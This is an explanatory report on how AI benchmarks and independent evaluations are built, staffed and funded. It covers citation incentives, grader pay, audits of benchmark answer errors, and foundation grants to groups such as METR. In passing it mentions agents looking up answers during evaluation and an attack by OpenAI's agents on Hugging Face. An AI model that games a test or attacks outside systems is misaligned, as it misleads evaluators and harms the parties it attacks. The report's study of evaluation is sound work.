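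Benchmark papers seem to do about as well as other papers once published, but this comparison leaves out how long each paper took, and results vary widely around the average. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority came into wide use. It adds that new benchmarks struggle to gain attention because researchers keep using the established ones. *LAND* (2026) found a similar concentration in neuromorphic computing, which bases its designs on the brain. Most papers in that field cite only a small subset of the available datasets.

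Benchmark papers by better-known researchers tend to be cited more. Chu and colleagues measured the prominence of each paper's leading author by h-index, the largest number *h* such that the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. They found a strong correlation, 0.71, between this h-index and the paper's citation rate. Prominent people may build better benchmarks, or other researchers may notice their work sooner, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an unknown researcher who builds an equally careful test probably can't count on the same reward.

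Most researchers use a benchmark to show that their own method works, so a popular benchmark isn't necessarily a careful one. A critic who says that it measures the wrong thing may get little credit. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that refusing to compete on the standard benchmarks is likely to significantly harm a researcher's career. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that benchmarks influence which styles of research can support a career. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they fit the way people use benchmarks in papers.

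### Launching a test and keeping it working

If academic rewards go mainly to new benchmarks, we would expect researchers to be slower to repair old ones. In the most direct test of this, Chu and colleagues found that papers with working code had significantly more citations than papers with no code available. They found no significant link between citations and the code's quality or how often its authors updated it, but at most 27 benchmarks had public code, so they could have missed a modest link.

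Only 39% of the benchmarks that Chu's team tried to run worked without changes. The usual problems were mismatched versions of software packages and file locations that existed only on the authors' own machines. But the same study offers some evidence that neglect isn't the whole explanation, since benchmark authors updated their code more often than other authors in the study did. Perhaps they care about their tests for reasons that citations don't capture, or perhaps people who use a benchmark complain more when it breaks.

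*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 free tools for testing whether models still work when someone tampers with their inputs or conditions change. Most came from academic groups. In January 2026, only five were active, meaning their code had changed in the past 180 days, while 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owner. By the study's estimate, half of the tools became inactive within about three years and five months, and only 30% were likely to stay active for five years. CleverHans was inactive despite having more than 6,400 GitHub stars, so even a popular tool can lose its maintainers.

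An inactive tool may still work, and some tools need few changes once they are finished. The study has no comparison with company tools or ordinary software, so it can't show that academic careers caused the decline. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on research software may fade after the related paper is published or the grant ends. That is plausible, and it would make funding as much a cause as careers. Cusati and Brown cite a result consistent with this explanation. Researchers spent thousands of hours trying to run 131 tools presented at two software engineering conferences and succeeded with only 76.

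The academic norm of publishing data lets others check a benchmark, but it can also shorten the benchmark's useful life. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) found that the vast majority of the benchmarks it rated did poorly on longevity. It attributes this more to the goals of academic authors than to bad design. Conferences strongly encourage these authors to publish their data so that others can repeat the work. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and high scores then mean little. Keeping the questions secret would make a test last longer but might make it harder to publish.

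Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of sixty language-model benchmarks, which found that models had reached the top of the scale on many of them. They say the field usually responds by building new benchmarks. This makes sense for researchers' careers, because a new benchmark produces a new paper and a repair usually doesn't. Cusati and Brown make a similar point about replication and shared infrastructure, which may not lead to a top-level publication or count towards promotion. There is less evidence about corrections. Reiter complains that language-technology researchers are reluctant to correct or retract flawed papers, but gives no count.

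### Students, untenured staff and tenured professors

These pressures don't affect everyone in a university equally. A doctoral student has only a few years to build a record before looking for a job, and one slow evaluation can take up much of that time. In the hiring data of Way and colleagues, people who had held a postdoctoral post, a temporary research job after the doctorate, had published more than those who hadn't. Among professors who started after 2002, 28% had held one, compared with 16% of those who started earlier. A postdoctoral post gives a careful researcher more time, but rivals can use the same time to write more papers.

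A benchmark can still help a student's career, particularly if a prominent adviser is a co-author. But the student usually moves on after a few years, and the next student needs a project of their own. This may be one reason academic tools stop being maintained, although none of the studies of maintenance tests this.

Assistant professors don't yet have permanent jobs, and their university will judge their record before granting tenure. In the sample used by *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), 85% of academics reached tenure between 6 and 14 years after their doctorate. That is long enough for a successful benchmark to collect citations, so launching one early could be a good career choice. Spending the same years maintaining somebody else's benchmark looks much riskier.

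Tenured professors have the most freedom. They keep their jobs whether they publish two papers or ten, which is fairly close to the fixed salary that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when important work is hard to measure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* compares the quantity, novelty and influence of academics' publications before and after tenure, but not how carefully they test things. Tenured staff could reasonably be expected to do more slow evaluations, though they still need grants, and students who need papers do much of the work in their groups. A professor who wants to spend three years on one evaluation may have to hire people who see the work as a job rather than a step towards an academic career.

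## How does low pay for research assistants and graders affect evaluation?

Hired staff do much of the detailed work in an evaluation. An advertisement for research assistants on a model-evaluation team, read out on the podcast The Nonlinear Library, described a job designing and building tasks, testing agents and reviewing their performance. Doctoral students often do similar work in university groups. Annotators label data, for example by marking which of two chatbot answers is better. Expert graders, such as doctors and lawyers, write questions in their own field, decide on the correct answers and judge work that software can't score.

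Some of these steps depend on skill and others mostly on time. Almost any careful person can check whether an agent booked the right flight, but only a chemist is likely to notice that the official answer to a chemistry question is wrong. Reading an agent's records takes less training but a lot of time. An assistant with an hour to read a long record might find that the agent looked up the answer, while one with two minutes would probably see only that the agent passed.

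### What the work pays

Pay varies widely, and only some of these workers are badly paid. The table compares annual pay in the United States. The professors' figures come from Hashim's June 2026 newsletter, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. The lower METR range comes from an advertisement that probably dates from late 2023, since METR describes Anthropic's first safety policy in it as recent. The higher range comes from METR's listing for a *Member of Technical Staff* (2026).

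| Position | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student on a National Science Foundation fellowship | 2025 | $37,000 |
| Professor of philosophy, political science or economics (medians) | 2026 | $80,000 to $124,000 |
| METR researcher | Probably late 2023 | $158,000 to $276,000 |
| METR researcher | March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |

Both ends of METR's salary range rose by about 80%, though the two jobs compared may not be identical. METR describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as competitive with those at top AI companies. A doctoral student also gets free tuition and a degree, but even the bottom of METR's 2026 range is more than seven times the student's stipend. A university group with a three-year grant of $300,000 could pay one person that minimum salary for about a year.

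According to Hashim, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as these professors. The gap is probably smaller in computer science, where professors tend to earn more than philosophers.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) used records of more than 1,000 legal, medical, engineering and financial professionals whom the platform micro1 hires by the task to help train and evaluate AI. On average, they earned about 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35–50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After allowing for profession, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

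Esposito and Zhang conclude that few people can write questions hard enough to separate the best AI models. In their cost model, harder questions cost more to write, and the cost rises faster as difficulty increases. The wage gap between the hardest and easiest tasks supports the idea that harder work costs more, but showing that costs accelerate would require wages at several levels in between. Part of the higher pay may also compensate for insecure work without benefits. Outsiders couldn't check the full wage analysis because it was in an unfinished companion paper.

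In this part of the market, the problem for evaluators is therefore that experts are expensive, not that pay is low. The platform gives each task a quality score, but Esposito and Zhang don't report whether better-paid people did better work.

### Do skilled people leave?

Someone who can evaluate a frontier model well can probably also get a job at the company that built it. Hashim names five academics who recently left for Anthropic or Google DeepMind: the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin. In July 2025, Eye on AI's *What I learned after spending a week ICML* described Meta offering some of the most sought-after technical researchers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

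These cases show that prominent people leave, but they are weak evidence about assistants. Money also may not be the main reason people leave. Hashim suggests that access may be even more tempting, because people outside the companies can't see the most advanced systems. If so, a university couldn't keep its evaluators just by matching a company's salary. Some people also leave the companies for independent evaluation, such as Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR.

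METR has much more money than a typical university group, so it is a useful test of whether money solves the problem. Its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Yet Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent rather than money. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's report on the interview.

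METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive. It attributes several good hires, including researchers from top doctoral programmes, to strong interest from candidates and to donors' support. METR wrote the report for donors, so it had some reason to emphasize success. But the two accounts are compatible, since an organisation can hire excellent people and still want many more. METR is also selective, and its hiring process can include a coding test, take-home work and a trial of about two days in person.

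METR's experience suggests that high salaries don't remove the shortage, at least in the short run. An evaluator with more money can hire people away from other employers quite quickly, but training new people takes years. Junior jobs are one way to train them. According to the advertisement on The Nonlinear Library, many research assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers. So if low pay keeps people out of assistant jobs now, evaluators may have fewer experienced people to hire later. This seems plausible, but the hiring reports don't test it.

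### Does cheap labour produce wrong answers?

An evaluator that can't afford experts can hire less skilled people. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, Heiner (2026) argues that teams using cheap labour get low-quality work. Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so the argument also promotes the company's product. Audits of well-known benchmarks are better evidence because they show how often the official answers are wrong.

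Students compiled MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from free online sources. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% in MMLU's official answers, with errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. It also says GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated, has substantially fewer errors. Expertise could explain the difference, but GPQA's questions also got more checking, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

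Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) also had expert writers, but the results were much worse. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the 2,500 questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most questions therefore earned no money, but anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

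FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The other 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create HLE, then ran its own check and arrived at an error rate of 18%.

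In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several AI models made eight attempts at the question, and the team's own experts decided whether to accept it. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For the others that looked repairable, two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, and a final group of experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose validity the team couldn't settle.

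The 73% figure includes many HLE questions with faulty wording rather than wrong answers, and some unsettled questions that may be fine, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Eight models scored 7–10 points higher on average after the revision. Human experts made the final decisions, but the team used models' answers as evidence, so some corrections may have moved the official answers towards the models' answers.

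Low pay for question writers doesn't explain the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam very well, since most of the writers were qualified. The review process looks like a better explanation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

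The organisers' method of choosing hard questions also made errors more likely. They tested each submission on leading AI models and rejected it if the models gave the official answer. About 13,000 questions got through, from more than 70,000 attempts. But when the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question gets through. Imagine 1,000 submissions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and models that solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter would keep 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. Errors would rise from 5% of the questions to about 21% before any human review. (These numbers are invented.)

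Money could still have helped if the organisers had spent it on more review time per question, which a higher hourly rate alone wouldn't have provided. Two hours of expert review for each of the 2,500 final questions, at an assumed $100 an hour, would have cost $500,000, as much as the prize pool.

Other audits point to causes that have little to do with careless workers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors in seven benchmarks to mechanical labelling rules, ambiguous questions and mistakes copied from earlier datasets. It also explains that because human labelling is expensive, teams often build new benchmarks from old ones and carry over the old errors. This would happen even if every human labeller were excellent.

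In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), experts reviewed nine benchmarks and found faults in the scoring software as well as in the answers. A program might accept "4" but reject "4.00". Heiner describes a similar fault in a test of office tasks, where the scoring software accepted phone numbers in only one format, which the instructions didn't specify. As a result, a weak model that made real mistakes and a strong one that mostly chose other formats both scored 20%. Paying subject experts such as chemists more wouldn't have prevented either fault, but paying engineers more might have.

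None of these audits isolates the effect of pay. That would require comparing similar workers on the same tasks at different pay rates, which no study appears to have done for the assistants and graders who work on AI evaluations. Comparing published evaluations wouldn't help much either, because few disclose the necessary details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems for what they disclosed about how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and 17 scored zero.

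### Do studies get smaller?

A team that hires only experts may have to run a smaller study. Heiner estimates that 1,000 tasks for coding agents would cost $15 million, assuming 60 hours of work per task by engineers who each cost $500,000 a year. Replacing the third that become too easy each year would cost another $5 million annually. These figures come from a vendor of expensive labour, but they illustrate how wages affect the size of a study.

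At $15,000 per task, or about $250 an hour, a budget of $300,000 buys 20 tasks. If two models each attempt those tasks once, the smallest gap between them that the team could reliably detect is about 31 percentage points. At $50 an hour, the same budget would buy 100 tasks, for which the same calculation gives a gap of 14 points.

The cheaper tasks might be worth having even if many of them were faulty. If 20 of the 100 were so broken that every model failed them, the other 80 could still detect gaps as small as about 16 points, roughly half the smallest gap the 20 expert tasks could detect. Cheaper labour can therefore be a sensible choice for ranking models. It is much less suitable for measuring how much a model can do, because a perfect model would score only 80%. If the faults happen to favour one model, buying more tasks of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

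There is less evidence from real studies. METR's second trial of AI tools paid programmers a third as much as its first and produced an unreliable result, but AI use had spread in the meantime, so it is unclear how much the lower pay contributed. Expert reviews of benchmarks are often small. In *Fantastic Bugs*, two medical professionals reviewed three medical tests, and one psychologist reviewed two mathematics tests. High fees may be the reason, or specialists with the time may be hard to find.

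### Can AI models do the work instead?

AI models already do some of the work of graders and assistants, and they are most useful for finding possible errors that a person can then check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious questions. Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, so a question stands out when strong models' answers are unexpectedly marked wrong. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. An expert could therefore find many errors without reading the whole benchmark.

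*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used AI reviewers to look for errors in a test of medical calculations. In the first stage, doctors agreed with the AI about the error in all seven cases. That is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often the AI is wrong, and checking only flagged cases can't show how many errors it missed.

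Automated checks can miss many flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its methods with expert labels for 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts considered flawed. Its best combination of methods flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine. Reviewing only those 11 would save experts a lot of time but leave five flawed questions in the benchmark. Nine flawed questions are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

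The results are less reassuring when AI models make the final judgement. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer. The method flagged 450 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the human label wrong in 191 of them. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The number of errors found can therefore vary fivefold depending on which AI judges an evaluator trusts and how much agreement the evaluator requires.

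AI graders can agree and still be wrong, because they can all miss the same thing. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used three models to sort 150 failed attempts by agents into seven kinds of failure. At least two models agreed on 88% of the attempts. But two of the seven kinds, which accounted for 45 attempts under the study's own rules, were never chosen by any model, because the records the models received left out the information that defined those kinds. For the other five kinds, the models' majority choice matched the rules 77% of the time. The paper states that this check isn't human validation.

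AI can also take over some of a research assistant's experimental work, at least for small budgets. In the test where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, METR estimated what skilled people would spend to make the same progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a human cost of about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, based on roughly 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Each of the six AI models was cheaper than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300. For two older models, METR found that the apparent gains were random noise.

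The best models in that test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer ones may well be cheaper than people for larger projects. Evaluators will probably need fewer hours of routine labour, but they will still need experts to settle disputed answers and check the AI's work. Those experts may also become harder to replace if AI takes over the junior jobs in which people learn to evaluate models.

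## How scarce are grants for independent evaluation, and who gives them?

Independent evaluators who have no paying customers depend mostly on grants. Funding for AI safety grew very quickly in 2026, but funders rarely say how much of it pays for evaluation. Their totals also cover training programmes, policy work and research on making models safer. The field can therefore look well funded even when a university group that wants to test a medical chatbot struggles to find a funder.

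### Who pays for the evaluations in system cards?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166 from outside. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes a small field, made up of a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies.

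A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplied much of the funding for outside evaluation. The study found that this concentration was significantly greater than chance would produce. In an invented example of such a test, ten funders make 100 grants. A common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the funders' shares, so ten equal funders score 0.10 and a single funder scores 1. If chance decided which funder made each grant, the score would average about 0.11 and rarely exceed 0.12. If three funders made 25 grants each and the other seven shared the remaining 25, the score would be about 0.20, far higher than chance would plausibly produce.

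Foundations differ enormously in size, and one very large foundation is enough to push the score well above chance, so it isn't very surprising that real funding doesn't look random. The result is good evidence that the concentration is real, but we can't tell from it whether the concentration does any harm.

The map also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, a limitation noted in the study. Disclosure is incomplete even among fairly open organisations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists only donations of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much each gave.

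The map starts from system cards, and developers choose which evaluations to cite in them. It may therefore leave out a university group that tests a model after its release, or whose findings the developer would rather ignore. This makes the map better evidence about the evaluations that developers use than about everyone who tests their models.

### The main sources of money

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has the broadest set of figures for 2026. Many are best guesses from public information, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give to each other. The table shows its estimates for seven funders. The average grant is the amount given in 2025 divided by the number of grants.

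| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Unknown | Unknown | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Unknown | Unknown | $100 million |
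| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | None | $250 million |

Coefficient gave nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total in this table. On the bulletin's estimates, its share would fall below 60% in 2026 as other funders give more, but these estimates are rough. For example, the bulletin got Longview's figure by doubling the amount for the first half of the year.

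Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter also warns that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. The bulletin's estimate of $1 billion may therefore be too high.

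The conditions attached to grants for independent evaluation are clearest in a call for projects that Open Philanthropy issued in 2025. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. Universities, nonprofits and companies could all apply, though companies had to meet a higher standard. New benchmarks had to test AI agents for abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. They also had to measure the ability or risk they claimed to measure, a quality called construct validity, and be difficult enough to remain useful as models improved. Applicants could instead propose work on the science of evaluation or on ways to give outsiders access to models.

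Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. Its average AI safety grant of $370,000 would have paid the participants in METR's first trial of AI coding tools five times over. The same amount would pay one METR researcher for about 15 months at the minimum salary advertised in 2026. Academic salaries are lower, so a university group could do more with the money, but still couldn't support a large permanent team.

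Governments pay for evaluation partly through their own institutes. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the average budget of these institutes at $10 million, and the newsletter ChinaTalk gives the same amount for the US institute, CAISI. Both mention the figure only in passing. If it is about right, METR's donors committed seven times a typical institute's annual budget in six months of 2026.

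Governments also fund outside evaluators. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute as a supporter and gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has a $10.9 million AI safety programme. But according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, that programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy, so it doesn't give applicants a funder fully separate from Open Philanthropy.

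Industry programmes tend to be smaller and closer to ordinary benchmark research. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that develops data for AI labs, committed $3 million to open benchmarks and datasets, with support from Hugging Face, Together AI and others. Selected teams get funding, help from engineers and data experts, and use of Snorkel's platform, so part of the $3 million may not be cash. The first projects include work with Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One of these projects corrected 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through typed commands, and added continuous checks. Academics get little career reward for such repairs, so even modest grants for them could be useful.

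Developers also give evaluators free model access and sometimes money, which can compromise the evaluators' independence. The OpenAI Foundation raises a related concern because it owns a large stake in OpenAI.

### How unevenly does the money fall?

METR had far more money than most evaluators even before 2026. RAND (2024), a research nonprofit, announced that the donors behind the Audacious Project had committed about $38 million to a joint project with METR. The two organisations planned to develop tests and run them on each new generation of frontier models before release.

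In 2024, METR received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's spending rate. METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026, it had raised $71 million in commitments, nearly five times that total.

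Donors may pay the $71 million in commitments over several years. If METR paid all 35 employees within its 2026 range for researchers, salaries would cost between $10 million and $18 million a year. The commitments would therefore cover salaries for at least four years, excluding computing and other costs. This fits the chief executive's statement that METR lacks skilled people rather than money.

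Other well-known nonprofits have also raised large sums. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI received these commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and several other funders. The group planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to offer long-term jobs. The money also pays for fellowships, workshops and policy work, so the total is a poor guide to FAR.AI's budget for testing models.

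FAR.AI's evaluators still needed separate money for at least one important project. Evaluations can depend on a private donor giving in time even when a public regulator needs them. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for use by the EU AI Office. A second grant gives $200,000 to Apart Research, a smaller nonprofit, for a six-month task force on the same subject. Founders Pledge says the office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, and that the nonprofits helping it needed money before an enforcement deadline.

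University groups usually compete for much smaller amounts. Snorkel has received hundreds of applications for its $3 million. Split equally among just 200 applicants, that would be $15,000 each, less than half the cost of running nine models once through the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Some applicants probably had other funding, and some proposals may have been poor, so the number of applications doesn't measure how much good work went unfunded. But the programme is too small to support most of its applicants.

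Small nonprofits can also wait a long time for an answer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient had declined the group's request for $1 million. The founder complained of hearing nothing during six-month grant cycles and of living on personal savings while waiting. This is one disappointed applicant's account, and Coefficient may have had good reasons to decline. The complaint about delay is still plausible, because Coefficient said in its own letter that its grantmakers' time is scarce, and the essay cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide.

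The shortage is worst outside rich countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, writing for the Eticas Foundation, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5 per cent of that, or at most about $21 million, goes to oversight and governance.

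Eticas has relied on scattered funding and its own limited resources, and funding conditions have sometimes prevented it from using a consistent method. For thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, it adapted its approach to the needs of GIZ, the German development agency, instead of doing its full audit. This makes it harder to compare results between countries.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the gap is "a funding problem" rather than a lack of capacity, because people develop the skills once somebody pays for audits. Eticas performs audits, so it would benefit if funders agreed. METR's trouble hiring is consistent with this argument because the two organisations are at very different stages. With $71 million, METR may run out of suitable people to hire, while an organisation with almost no money can't hire the people it finds.

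### What happened to Redwood's income?

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with an alarming figure. The nonprofit Redwood Research saw its revenue fall from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The essay presents this as a sign of how fragile independent safety work is. The tax data in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm the figure, but also show why a single year can mislead:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
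|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

In 2021, Redwood's income was nearly six times its spending. American nonprofits generally record an unconditional grant as income when the donor commits it, even if the money is for several years of work. A large commitment can therefore raise reported income in one year and leave it low in the following years. Over the four years, Redwood's contributions averaged $8.8 million a year and its spending $7.7 million. It finished 2024 with enough money to continue for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending.

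The essay also says that Redwood's assets dropped from $12 million to $6.5 million. That is correct for total assets, but Redwood's liabilities also fell by $3.6 million, so its net assets (total assets minus liabilities) fell by only $1.8 million.

The fall in Redwood's spending also needs correcting for two grants it gave in 2023, which GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists at $5.1 million in total. Without them, Redwood would have spent about $7.5 million that year. Spending still fell by roughly 60% from that lower figure, and the combined pay of executives and other staff fell from $3.3 million to $0.7 million. Redwood did become much smaller, but the filings don't show whether donors withdrew or Redwood needed less money because it had already decided to shrink.

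The organisation was still operating in 2026, when it worked with METR to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The essay is right that a few large grants can make a nonprofit's income vary widely from year to year, but a bad year after several good ones isn't necessarily a crisis. METR's filings may show a similar fall in income after 2026, even if it has plenty of money.

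### Can one project after another support continuous testing?

Developers release new models faster than many funders award grants. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026 and that of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, less than three months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 applications between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. A developer could easily replace a model before an evaluator received the grant to test it. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, aims to decide in two months and to run four rounds a year, which would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

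A gap in funding matters most after the first study. Suppose a test costs $300,000 to build and $100,000 a year to run and repair (the figures are invented). A two-year grant of $500,000 covers all of this. In the third year, the team needs another $100,000, which is good value for a test that already works. But if the team has to apply for that money as a new project, a funder may prefer to pay for something new. By the time the team finds the money, the engineer who understood the software may have left.

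The twelve African projects studied by Adan and colleagues all relied on short-term support. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, applied separately to five short-term sources. Lelapa AI, a South African company, trained and tested a language model on eight powerful processors, using free Microsoft credits. None of the five projects that measured models' abilities documented access to computing power beyond its current study.

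Philanthropic grants gave evaluators more control than company credits did. Because a funder can't withdraw a grant at will, Adan and colleagues treat it as belonging to the evaluator, but only for the funded period. This helps explain their high independence rating for Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation.

Computing power wasn't always the main obstacle. Sunbird needed only about 20 hours of processor time for one of its studies. A Spanish-led evaluation of AI for fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for that study, but African researchers didn't design the evaluation or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the hospitals. A permanent team might have changed that, but more money for computing would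 have done little.

The South African SAfriSenti project had no outside funding and used its university's hardware and some rented computing. It relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited its size. Its success suggests that independent evaluation doesn't always need a rich funder, but the same approach seems much less likely to work for testing every major model over the next five years.

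Adan and colleagues argue that project funding poorly suits continuous testing, so more short grants wouldn't solve the problem. The cases support this, but they include no comparison with similar teams that had standing funding. METR is a rough comparison. Between March and September 2026, it reviewed two Anthropic risk reports, tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and evaluated two new models before release. This would be hard to do while assembling a new team for each job. But METR also had exceptional staff and access, so we can't credit the result to its funding alone.

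Short grants let a funder try many groups and stop paying the ones that do poor work. A funder can keep some of that control by making repeated grants for general support, as Coefficient has done with Epoch AI. Coefficient made larger general grants to Epoch every year from 2022 to 2026, growing from about $2 million to $22.7 million. With general support, Epoch doesn't have to present all of its work as a new project, though it still depends on the next renewal.

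### Do a few funders decide what gets tested?

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share of AI safety research funding since 2017 at 30–40%, or about $336 million, while the bulletin's 2025 figures put its share at nearly three-quarters. The estimates probably differ because the two sources cover different years and define the field differently. The essay's figure also calls for caution, because the essay elsewhere describes the same $336 million as Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011. That can't be right, since Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025 alone.

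One funder's rules can affect many applicants. Someone who wanted to build a benchmark for bias in hiring software, for example, would have had trouble meeting the requirement about global catastrophe in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found that tests of general ability are common but testing for social effects, such as bias and environmental impact, is uneven. Funding may be one reason, but the same pattern could arise because developers care more about ability scores or because social effects are harder to measure.

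Funders can also have ties to the companies that their grantees assess. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Jaan Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices. Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times. The lower scores are evidence against simple favouritism, but they don't show what rating a group with a different funder would have given.

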